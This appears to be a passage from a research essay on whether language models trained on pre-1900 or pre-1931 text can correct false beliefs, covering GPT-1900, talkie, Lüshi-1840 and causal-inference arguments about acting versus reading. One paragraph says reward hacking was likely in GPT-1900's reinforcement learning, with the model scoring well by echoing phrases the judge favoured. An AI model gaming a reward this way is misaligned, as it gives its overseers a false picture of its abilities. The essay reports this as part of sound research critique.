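Researchers can train a model on text from a period when nearly everyone held a particular false belief. These historical-text models, which some developers call "vintage" models, are the closest available match to Silver's thought experiment about a flat-earth society. To test his claim with one, researchers would have to establish that the model holds the old belief, show it evidence against that belief, and make sure that it had not already read the right answer somewhere. No model released by late 2026 has passed a test that meets all three conditions.

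### GPT-1900

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is the closest example so far of a model that keeps false beliefs from historical text. Hla trained the 3.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 22 billion tokens of text intended to date from before 1900. It favoured the concepts of classical physics over those of modern physics, and more training on physics text from the period strengthened this preference. A preference for old concepts is weaker than a false belief, however, because a model could assign a higher probability to "aether" than to "quantum" only because "aether" appears more often in its training text.

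Hla then used reinforcement learning to train the model on experimental results that contradict the old physics. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's published description of one version, the model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation or radioactive decay.

In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were only a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. Experimenters found instead that brighter light frees more electrons, while the energy of the fastest ones depends on the light's frequency. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets. The fastest electrons then leave with an energy of

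E = hν − φ,

where ν is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant and φ is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal. To get this far from the observations, GPT-1900 would have had to give up the assumption that light delivers its energy continuously.

This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and Hla names a later version, v11, as the best. It is hard to tell from the score how much the model improved, because Hla lists no score from before the reinforcement learning. Hla also picked the point in training where the test score was highest, which tends to make a result look better than it is.

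Even a perfect score would not show that interaction with the world had corrected GPT-1900's beliefs, because the model only read descriptions of experiments and never ran one. A modern language model, which had learned twentieth-century physics from its own training text, judged the answers. The reward therefore favored answers that a well-read modern reader would approve of.

The prompts also pointed to the faulty assumption. Finding it is a large part of such a discovery, since a physicist in 1900 who saw a strange result could have blamed the instruments, the metal or some unknown property of electrons.

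Reward hacking was also likely. A model this small could score well by learning phrases that the judge associated with the right theory, without being able to use the theory for anything else. Hla warns readers to expect good answers only on physics prompts. If the model had changed its belief about light, it should also reason differently when asked to design a light meter or correct a textbook, but Hla tested it only on more problems about contradictions.

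The training text is also a problem, because Hla states in a later description, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", without giving the amount. Even a hundredth of one percent of 22 billion tokens would be 2.2 million tokens, or more than a dozen books. A single popular account of Einstein's work might be enough to teach the model the idea that light comes in packets. Hla has since built a separate series of models by taking a base trained only on pre-1900 text and training it further with five passes through physics texts filtered for anachronisms.

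### A model taught by geocentric astronomers

The belief that the Earth stands still at the centre of the universe more closely resembles belief in a flat Earth. De Bernardis (2026) studied it in two experiments, reported in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*. In the first, De Bernardis trained a model with 110 million parameters on 2,851 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, after removing works on astronomy and passages that mentioned topics such as Copernicus or the Earth's orbit. De Bernardis then trained a copy of the model further on astronomy from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *De Caelo*.

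Each model completed each of 112 sentence openings 15 times. One opening, for example, was a statement that planets sometimes seem to move backwards, followed by "this is because". Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the completions.

After the model was trained on the old astronomers' texts, the share of its completions that mentioned the Earth moving fell from 8.3 to 5.7 percent. More surprisingly, the share that clearly put a motionless Earth at the centre also fell, from 3.3 to 1.9 percent. The model mostly became vaguer. The share of completions with no clear position rose from 41 to 55 percent, and the model made more use of hedges such as "it seems" and "according to", which are common in medieval scholarship.

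One completion included the claim that "the whole earth moves on its axis", in a muddled passage about Saturn and Jupiter. De Bernardis does not claim that the model reasoned its way to this, and about 94 percent of the completions were only partly coherent. The words may have come from a passage that the filter missed, since the general collection included fairly recent books, or from an ancient author who raised the idea to reject it, as Ptolemy did. A model this small is a poor test of whether errors in training text can be corrected from that text alone, because it can't sustain an argument for several sentences.

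The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary modern model with about seven billion parameters. De Bernardis trained it further on the same historical astronomy texts and collected 560 completions before and after. Geocentric completions rose from 8 to 16 percent, while those describing a moving Earth fell from 21 to 3 percent. On these figures alone, the model seems to have partly adopted the geocentric view.

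De Bernardis also labelled how each completion explained things, counting explanations as premodern if they relied on celestial spheres, epicycles and similar machinery. Almost every geocentric completion was premodern in this sense, so

P(geocentric) ≈ P(geocentric | premodern) × P(premodern).

The share of all completions that were premodern in style and said the Earth stands still rose from 0.243 × 0.309 ≈ 0.08 before the extra training to 0.235 × 0.654 ≈ 0.15 after it. The model wrote like a premodern astronomer roughly twice as often (the second factor), but when it did so it was no more likely than before to say that the Earth stands still (the first). By the definition used here, this is mostly imitation and not a new false belief. Imitation doesn't fully explain the results, because the share of premodern completions in which the Earth moved fell from 13 to 2 percent, and vaguer completions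 replaced most of these.

The prompts mentioned facts that ancient astronomers already knew and had explained in their own way. De Bernardis did not show either model an observation those astronomers couldn't explain, such as the full set of phases of Venus, which Galileo used against Ptolemy's system.

### Talkie and its modern twin

When a small model fails to correct an error, it is unclear whether the cause is the text or the model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, reduced this problem by training a much larger model. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They then trained it to hold conversations, starting with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias.

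Talkie gives many old-fashioned answers, but its beliefs are harder to determine. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it considered a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* describes a conversation in which it predicted that another world war would break out in 1936. A model that gives both answers has no consistent belief about whether there would be another world war. Both answers are also forecasts, which nobody in 1930 could have checked by experiment.

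Other answers were wrong even for 1930. The model predicted that steamships in 2026 would take ten days from London to New York, although the fastest liners of 1930 crossed the Atlantic in about five. Another answer was that talking pictures would "never replace silent films". By the end of 1930, Hollywood had almost stopped making silent films, and newspapers in the training text presumably reported this. The developers showed only one answer, so it could be a false belief that text failed to correct or an imitation of somebody writing in 1928. Asking the model to run a cinema in 1930 would help to distinguish these possibilities.

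Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks. The twin is useful for testing Silver's claim because it shows what the same network can do when its text contains the right answers.

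The twin does not control for the quality of the text, though. Software converts scanned images of pages printed before 1931 into text for the model, and it makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. If talkie overlooked a clue in an old astronomical table, that might be because the software had garbled the numbers.

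Talkie's developers gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a language that dates from the 1990s, and asked for new programs. The models solved only very simple problems. For example, given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. It had picked up a rule from its context that its training text could not have contained. This is evidence of learning but not of belief revision, because the model had no earlier belief about Python to give up. The developers did not try to argue talkie out of a false belief, and this test is the closest their announcement comes to that.

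Talkie's developers planned to follow it in the summer of 2026 with a model at the level of GPT-3. Later that year, *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) listed historical-text models, including talkie but no successor by the same team. The list also includes a newer model from another team, TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026), which has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913.

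The choice of training texts matters as well as the amount. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on about 16 billion words from 1800 to 1875. Parliamentary and legal documents made up 37 percent of the collection, and works of science less than 2 percent. Such a model can pick up a Victorian scientific error from novels and speeches when its training data includes few of the measurements that count against it. The model's most quoted mistake, describing a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", is a hallucination, since no Victorian believed this and the training data contained nothing about electronic computers.

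### Finding out what a model has read

Talkie's developers tried to filter out everything written after 1930, but some of it got through. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and the 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some modern documents are misdated in library catalogues, and some old books include later prefaces or footnotes. Modern AI systems that transcribe old pages also sometimes insert modern facts.

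Post-training can also bring back what the filter removed. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and later trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They admit this makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After similar training, the smaller version wrote its answers like listicles.

Liu's attempt to build a Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 shows how badly the dating can go wrong. The available collections of old Chinese books give no publication dates, so Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Half the training text came from books dated this way. The resulting collection included twentieth-century writing and almost nothing from the two centuries before 1840.

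Liu gave the model the names of the Qing dynasty's reigns in order, up to the one current in 1840. The model ranked the first character of the next reign's name as the most likely to follow, although that reign began in 1851. This showed that its training data included later text. Liu then used a language model to re-date the books, removed suspicious passages, and trained a new model, Lüshi-1840, with 983 million parameters, on 12,262 books containing 1.28 billion characters. The new model ranked the same character 203rd.

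Liu also measured how surprising the model found histories of different years. If h is the average number of bits per character that a model needs to encode a passage, the measure is

r = h(Lüshi-1840) / h(modern model).

Dividing by a modern model's figure adjusts for some passages being harder for every model. For events up to 1820, r was 0.958, and for events after 1840 it was 1.326, which is 1.38 times as high. When Liu compared modern models with one another in the same way, the ratio was close to 1.

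To test whether missing text caused the rise, Liu trained two smaller models that differed only in whether their training text included the later court records and some other later books. Adding this text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records start. This is good evidence that Lüshi-1840 contains much less information about the years after 1820 than about those before.

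A model can be generally ignorant of a period and still have read a sentence from it that affects its answers. Liu searched the new collection for signs of modern writing that the cleaning had not targeted, and found at least four whole books that may be later than 1840. They make up 0.05 percent of the text. A medical classic also still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests of the model would have revealed any of this material, yet the experiment on planted medical claims suggests that even a tiny share of the text can affect a model's answers.

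Liu did not show Lüshi-1840 evidence against anything it believed. When Liu asked about trains, using a nineteenth-century term meaning "fire-wheel carriage", the model explained that the carriage got its name because it has the force of fire. Anyone could guess that from the words, which suggests that the model had little information about trains.

### Why a modern model cannot take the test

A large modern model has learned how physics developed after 1900, and telling it to reason like a physicist of that year does not remove this knowledge. Prompting it this way and seeing whether evidence changes its conclusions would still be easier than training a new model only on historical text. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small test of whether the later knowledge matters.

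The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI five pairs of rival explanations and asked it which one in each pair was the reinterpretation. Three pairs came from the history of science, including Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The researchers constructed the other two pairs as controls. They asked about each pair twelve times under each condition. Random guessing would be right half the time.

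| | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two constructed pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five pairs | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Including statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data made no clear difference. Relativity was the only disguised case the model still got right, because it contains the expression 1/√(1 − v²), which is recognisable even when the names around it are changed. The researchers conclude that on these five cases the model behaved as if it were recalling the answers rather than judging the explanations.

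The sample is too small to support much more, because the 60 answers in each condition are repeated answers about only five pairs. The researchers do not claim that the result holds for other pairs. The model also did much worse on the constructed pairs when the names changed, though it presumably had not read about them, so meaningful names may help a model to reason as well as to remember. Still, the drop on quasicrystals is a good reason to distrust a modern model that seems to rediscover something it has already read about.

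### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would need a historical-text model that can reason coherently. It would also need perhaps thirty beliefs that nearly everyone held before the model's cutoff and that later evidence overturned. Researchers would first use the tests of belief described earlier to check that the model really holds each one.

Researchers would then search the training text for observations that contradict each belief. If prediction is enough to correct errors, the model should be less likely to hold a false belief when that text gives good reason to doubt it. They could test this without showing the model anything new.

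For the beliefs that remain, the researchers would make three copies of the model. In the case of light, the first copy would read plain reports of photoelectric measurements, with no hint about which assumption had failed. The second would control a simulated lamp, choose its colour and brightness, predict the energy of the electrons and then see the measured value. The third would see exactly the same settings and measurements as the second but choose none of them. The second and third copies would earn a reward of

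R = −(predicted energy − measured energy)²,

so that no modern judge's opinion could enter.

If Silver is right, only the second copy should give up the false belief. If the third copy does equally well, observing was enough and choosing the experiments added nothing. If the first copy does too, reading was enough. Afterwards, the researchers would repeat all the original tests of belief without the simulator, because a model could learn to predict what the electrons do and still describe light as before.

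To control for leaked knowledge, the researchers would repeat the experiment in a second simulator in which the old theory is true. A model that follows the evidence should give up the wave theory in the first simulator and keep it in the second. A model whose training text included Einstein's answer, even in a stray footnote, might give it up in both. If the models abandoned 60 percent of the old beliefs when the evidence contradicted them and 45 percent when it supported them, only the 15-percentage-point difference would count as correction by evidence. The researchers could also add known amounts of later writing to some of the training collections, as Liu did with the court records, to find out how little it takes to change the result.

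Size is the main obstacle. De Bernardis's small models could not sustain an argument, and talkie can write only the simplest programs. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That might be enough for the experiment with light, but less text survives from people who held older false beliefs.

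## What acting reveals that reading does not

Suppose an illness has a mild form and a severe form, and doctors mostly give a remedy to patients with the mild form. Even if the remedy does nothing, patients who take it will recover more often than those who don't. Someone who reads the doctors' records may well conclude that the remedy works, while someone who gives it to patients at random will find that it makes no difference. Silver's third premise, that acting supplies evidence missing from text, is most convincing in cases like this.

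### Observation, intervention and reward

A learner observes a variable when it finds out a value that it did not set, such as whether a patient took the remedy. An intervention sets the value, regardless of what would normally have determined it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the standard notation do(X = x) for an intervention that sets the variable X to x. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone has set X to x.

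Suppose there are 100 mild cases, of which 90 percent recover, and 100 severe cases, of which 30 percent recover, with or without the remedy. If 80 mild and 20 severe patients take it, then

P(recovery | remedy) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

The patients who don't take it are 20 mild and 80 severe cases, so

P(recovery | no remedy) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

If a coin toss decides who takes the remedy, about half the patients in each group have the mild form, and

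P(recovery | do(remedy)) = P(recovery | do(no remedy)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

Severity is a confounder because it affects both who takes the remedy and who recovers. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, since the gap between 78 and 42 percent would be the same with 200 million patients. If the records also showed how ill each patient was, a reader could compare the mild cases and find that 90 percent recovered with or without the remedy. So the reader needs a trial only if nobody recorded the confounder, perhaps because nobody had thought of it.

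Acting alone is not enough to correct a false belief. A doctor who gives the remedy to patients who look strong, and watches what happens to them, will reproduce the misleading figures herself. She has to decide who gets the remedy independently of how ill they are, for example by tossing a coin. A shipwreck that cut off the supply for a month could serve almost as well, even though nobody planned it as an experiment.

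A reward is a number that scores an outcome, and a learner can get less information from it than from an observation. If the doctor earns a point for every patient who recovers, she will average 0.60 points per patient whether she treats everyone or no one, so she has no reward-based reason to stop using the remedy. If she is instead scored on the recovery rate among the patients she treats, and can choose whom to treat, her best policy is to treat only mild cases. She would then score 0.90, and the remedy would look even better than before.

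### Reading about someone else's trial

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, argued that this is a basic limit on systems that learn from data. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes his argument that a system which optimises some property of its data while "making no reference to the world outside the data" can only learn associations. Richens and Everitt cite a similar theorem, which states that even complete observational knowledge is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. In the example, 78 and 42 percent are correct answers to observational questions, but nobody could work out the 60 percent figure from them alone.

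Lampinen and colleagues reply that text is not purely observational. Experimental data are still experimental when someone reads them in a paper. A report that 60 percent of patients recovered in each randomly chosen group would supply the missing figure. Pearl's argument therefore applies to a model trained only on passive records of who took what, but not to one also trained on reports of experiments, although that model still has to work out which reports to trust.

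A report also contains only what its writer thought worth mentioning. *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning* (Gauthier and Mordatch, 2016) describes a hypothetical agent that is carrying a box of eggs and knows its surroundings only through text. The agent asks whether there is a table nearby, learns that there is one to its left, and puts the box on it. The table is missing a leg, so the box slides off and the eggs break. The agent could have asked about the legs, but not about everything that might be wrong with the table.

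The agent discovered the table's missing leg by acting, but it could have seen this by looking, without losing the eggs. Gauthier and Mordatch use the example to argue for giving agents visual input. Richer observation could also correct many other errors that seem to need interaction.

### A model that treats its own choices as evidence

Imitation can also create a false belief that isn't in the text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't mention that the expert knew where the prize was.

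Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that someone opens, and o what they find. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. When the model watches the expert reach for box 1, it can use Bayes' rule to infer that the prize is there:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

This is correct, because the expert's choice depends on where the prize is. But suppose the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it will apply the same formula and become certain that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

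The model should treat its own choice as an intervention. Its choice didn't depend on where the prize was, so the choice carries no information about that:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½.

It should therefore expect a prize with a probability of one half, where the deluded model expects one with certainty. After the box is open, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

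P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The deluded formula differs from the correct one only by including the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ, the location of the prize, would have made this choice. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the correct formula implies that the prize is in box 2. The deluded formula gives zero probability to both boxes, because an expert who knew where the prize was would never have opened the box with the frog.

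Experts who sometimes make mistakes cause a subtler problem. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, in which the best one paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert played the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model treats its own play as the expert's, playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, this should divide the odds by three, since a loss has a probability of 0.25 on the best machine and 0.75 on the others. The net effect is to double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in a machine that has just lost.

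In two of the three sample runs, the deluded model settled mostly on a bad machine. In one of these, it played the same machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. When the model treated its past plays as interventions, it tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs.

An agent can act, see the results, and still keep a false belief because it misunderstands where its own actions came from. Something similar can happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine an assistant at a fast-food restaurant that says there are cheeseburgers on the menu. When the customer corrects it, the assistant agrees that there are tacos, but it offers cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. The assistant predicts each new sentence from text that includes its own earlier sentence, which it treats as though someone who knew the menu had written it. Developers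 can reinforce a model's errors in the same way if they later train it on text it generated.

Training the model interactively can remove the delusion. In the scheme that Ortega and colleagues propose, the model predicts which box the expert would open and then opens one itself. The expert, who can see where the prize is, says which box was right, and the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that box. The model also predicts what it will find, and a second loss compares this prediction with the contents of the box it opened. Its own choices during this training don't depend on where the prize is, so it finds a frog half the time and learns to assign probability one half to a prize after choosing for itself.

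Recorded demonstrations cannot replace this training in general. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. A record of an expert opening box 2 on another day doesn't help, because the prize was probably somewhere else that day. Ortega and colleagues stress that even an unlimited number of records would not solve the problem without some assumption about what the experts knew. The delusion disappears if the model can see what the expert saw, such as a label on the box, and Ortega and colleagues expect it to be negligible in many practical tasks.

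This is the clearest theoretical case of a false belief that a model acquires from passive data and loses through interaction. But the belief is about what the model's own choices reveal, not about a fact such as the shape of the Earth. Training on the model's own outputs may be enough to correct it, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this could be one benefit of training on human preferences.

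### Learning to experiment from records

A model that only reads may still learn how to run an experiment. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training agents purely to imitate an expert and then letting them act. Each task had five variables with a new set of causal links between them. The expert set each variable in turn, saw how the others changed, and used the results to make one variable as large as possible.

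In the training examples, D never affected E, directly or indirectly, although the two could be correlated because something else affected both. In the test tasks, D was the strongest influence on E. An agent that had only memorised which variables affected which in training would have failed, but the imitators ran their own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Their choices matched the best strategy more closely than simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. The agents did not succeed when they could only observe the variables at test time, and not set them.

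In a larger version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five were relevant. The agents learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations that had never appeared in their training examples.

These results don't contradict the argument about the two boxes, because the expert in that argument acts on knowledge that is missing from the records. In these experiments, the expert starts out ignorant and learns from trials whose results the imitator also sees, so the imitator can learn the whole method. Scientific papers are more like the records of these trials, at least when they report the experiments that led to a conclusion.

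Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that had only been pretrained. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It could change an object's features, observe which change led to a reward, and then choose between several new objects. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could apply the method to the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The experimenters had also selected examples that worked well on the two familiar features, so the result shows what a base model could do with a good prompt rather than what it would do unprompted.

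Explanations also determined what agents learned from ambiguous data. In one set of training tasks, the object that earned the reward always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which of the three mattered. Agents that learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and those whose explanations mentioned texture chose by texture. This helps a learner when the explanations are correct, but the data fitted every explanation equally well, so a wrong one would presumably have influenced the agents just as much. A textbook arguing that the earth is flat could mislead a reader in the same way.

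The tasks had few variables, no feedback loops and a short list of possible actions. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models with some interactive training to experiment more reliably. But their results separate discovering a causal link from learning how to find one, which Silver's argument combines. An agent may need to intervene to discover a link that nobody has reported, but it can learn the method from other people's records.

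### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where patients have had a new treatment and has to judge their risks without experimenting on them.

The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its mind. For a simplified version, suppose a forecaster moves to a ward where everyone gets the useless remedy, and bets on whether each patient's record will say "recovered". A careless clerk marks a random share q of the records "not recovered" whatever happened, and the forecaster knows q. The chance of a record saying "recovered" is

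(1 − q) · P(recovery | do(remedy)).

Betting on recovery is the better choice as long as the probability of recovery is above one half. A forecaster who knows that the true rate is 0.60 will switch when q passes 0.17. One who uses the 0.78 from the old records won't switch until q reaches 0.36, and will make losing bets in between. An observer can therefore work out which rate the forecaster is using from the value of q at which they switch. Richens and Everitt do this for every variable that affects the reward, using many combinations of interventions.

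For a perfect agent, the method recovers the exact causal model in almost all environments. For an agent that falls slightly short, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, a good causal model is sufficient for making good decisions under these changes. The assumptions are demanding, because the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable, and its decisions may affect only the reward, as with a bet or a diagnosis. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop the second assumption.

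Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents whose actions do change their environment. The agent has to pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

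|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate comes from giving the agent goals that it can reach in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed. For P = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps and 0.07 if it can handle goals of 101 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have learned these probabilities.

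The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and fully visible to the agent, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Later work has looked at weaker conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of their environment, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no imperfect agent can meet a fixed standard on every goal. Good performance on a suitable set of goals can still guarantee that the part of the agent's model used for those goals is accurate.

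These theorems give Silver less support than their titles might suggest, because they concern what a capable agent has learned, regardless of how it learned it. In a small experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random actions in an environment with 20 states, then recovered models of the environment from the agents. The models were more accurate when the agents could handle longer goals. The agents had not chosen any of the recorded actions. Random selection had removed the confounding, as assigning treatments by coin toss does in a trial.

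A capable agent can also have false beliefs. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound for δ = 0.1 and n = 101 allows an error nearly five times as large as the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. An agent can also achieve all its goals while being wrong about which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. Richens and colleagues add that their result shows the agent's behaviour contains a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows what is in it. An agent could therefore say that the Earth is flat even though it plans its voyages as if the Earth were round.

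### Lack of meaning and false belief

Some critics of text-only training object instead that a model's words don't refer to anything if the model has never encountered the world. The psychologist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who speaks no Chinese can't learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

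*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's proposed solution to the problem. A system would first use its senses to learn to tell objects apart and sort them into categories. The names of these categories would give it a basic vocabulary, which it could combine to build the meanings of all other words. Even on this account, a learner needs direct experience for only some of its words.

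In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply the argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, and argue that nothing can learn this relation from expressions alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers.

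The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment can manage small talk. When the woman it is messaging sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, the octopus can only reply with vague praise that suited similar messages before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, and Bender and Koller argue that it can't help. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they asked it a similar question.

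An AI assistant from 2026 would probably give her sensible advice, because it has read many accounts of bears, while the octopus has read only two people's messages. This counts against the prediction that a system trained on text must fail such a test, but Bender and Koller could still argue that the assistant doesn't understand its own advice.

The octopus argument, whether or not it is right about meaning, concerns a different problem from false belief. If the octopus's word "coconut" doesn't refer to coconuts, then its message "coconuts sink" expresses no belief about them, true or false. A successful grounding argument would therefore undermine Silver's claim as well, because his model has to understand the sentence "the Earth is flat" well enough to be wrong about it. People whose words are grounded can still hold false beliefs. Flat-earthers have walked on the Earth all their lives,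 and their word for it refers to the same planet as everyone else's, but they are wrong about its shape.

Bender and Koller warn against confusing what speakers mean with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. An octopus that learned exactly what the islanders meant would also learn their mistakes. Connecting words to objects lets a learner have beliefs about those objects but doesn't ensure that the beliefs are true.

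In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière point out that Harnad's argument was aimed only at AI systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. They think language models, which compute with lists of numbers instead, face a similar problem. They argue that some language models can overcome it, especially after human-preference training, because their internal states then have the right kind of causal history connecting them to the world. In their view, a model's words can refer to things without the model having a body or a camera. Like Hofweber and colleagues' argument about belief, this depends on raters, who can connect a model's words to the world and still reward answers that share their misconceptions.

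### Which concepts a model can recover from text

Experiments can show how much of an ordinary concept is available in text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and language models rate about 4,442 words. Some questions, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind, weren't about any particular sense or movement. Others were, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

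Xu and colleagues tested two models trained on text alone, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. For each kind of rating, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the kinds of rating for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| | Not about senses or movement (7 kinds) | Senses (6 kinds) | Movement (5 kinds) |
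|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

They also compared how the models' and people's ratings grouped the words, for example whether pasta came out closer to noodles than to roses. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was only slightly lower on the sensory ratings than on the more abstract ones, but much lower on the movement ratings. For the Google models, it was much lower on both.

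The models trained on images gave vision-related ratings closer to people's. Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where several of the researchers work, presents this as a test of whether grounding improves a model. The test is rough because GPT-4 and Gemini are also newer than the models they were compared with and differ from them in other ways. Training on images is passive observation, so any benefit from it would not show that a model has to act.

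A model that gives an unusual rating for how much people use their torsos with flowers may have a poor idea of human experience, but that isn't a false belief about flowers. People who cannot smell would also give unusual ratings. The weak results on movement fit the story of the TEA laser, whose builders learned something from handling it that they didn't publish. All four models are several generations old and were post-trained, so the study is only indirect evidence about what a large base model could learn from text today.

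### False beliefs that no feasible action would expose

An agent may keep a false belief because it never tries the action that would reveal the mistake. A long enough voyage, for instance, would expose the error of Silver's flat-earther. Other false beliefs would survive every action the agent could reasonably take, and these may include beliefs of the following kinds.

- Beliefs about past events that left no trace. If a merchant's letters burned a thousand years ago, no experiment will show what he wrote in them.

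- Beliefs about what would have happened to one particular person. A doctor can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Recovery rates of 60 percent in both groups of a trial are what a useless remedy would produce, but so would a remedy that cured 40 percent of patients and prevented another 40 percent from recovering. Breaking the results down by severity would lower the limit to 20 percent each in the earlier example, and repeating the trial would not lower it further.

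- Beliefs about very small effects. With 100 patients in each group and a recovery rate of about 60 percent, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points. Narrowing this to one point would take more than 18,000 patients in each group, which may be more than ever catch the disease.

- Beliefs that would be too harmful to test. Doctors who are convinced that a useless remedy saves lives will refuse to withhold it, so the false belief itself prevents the trial that would correct it.

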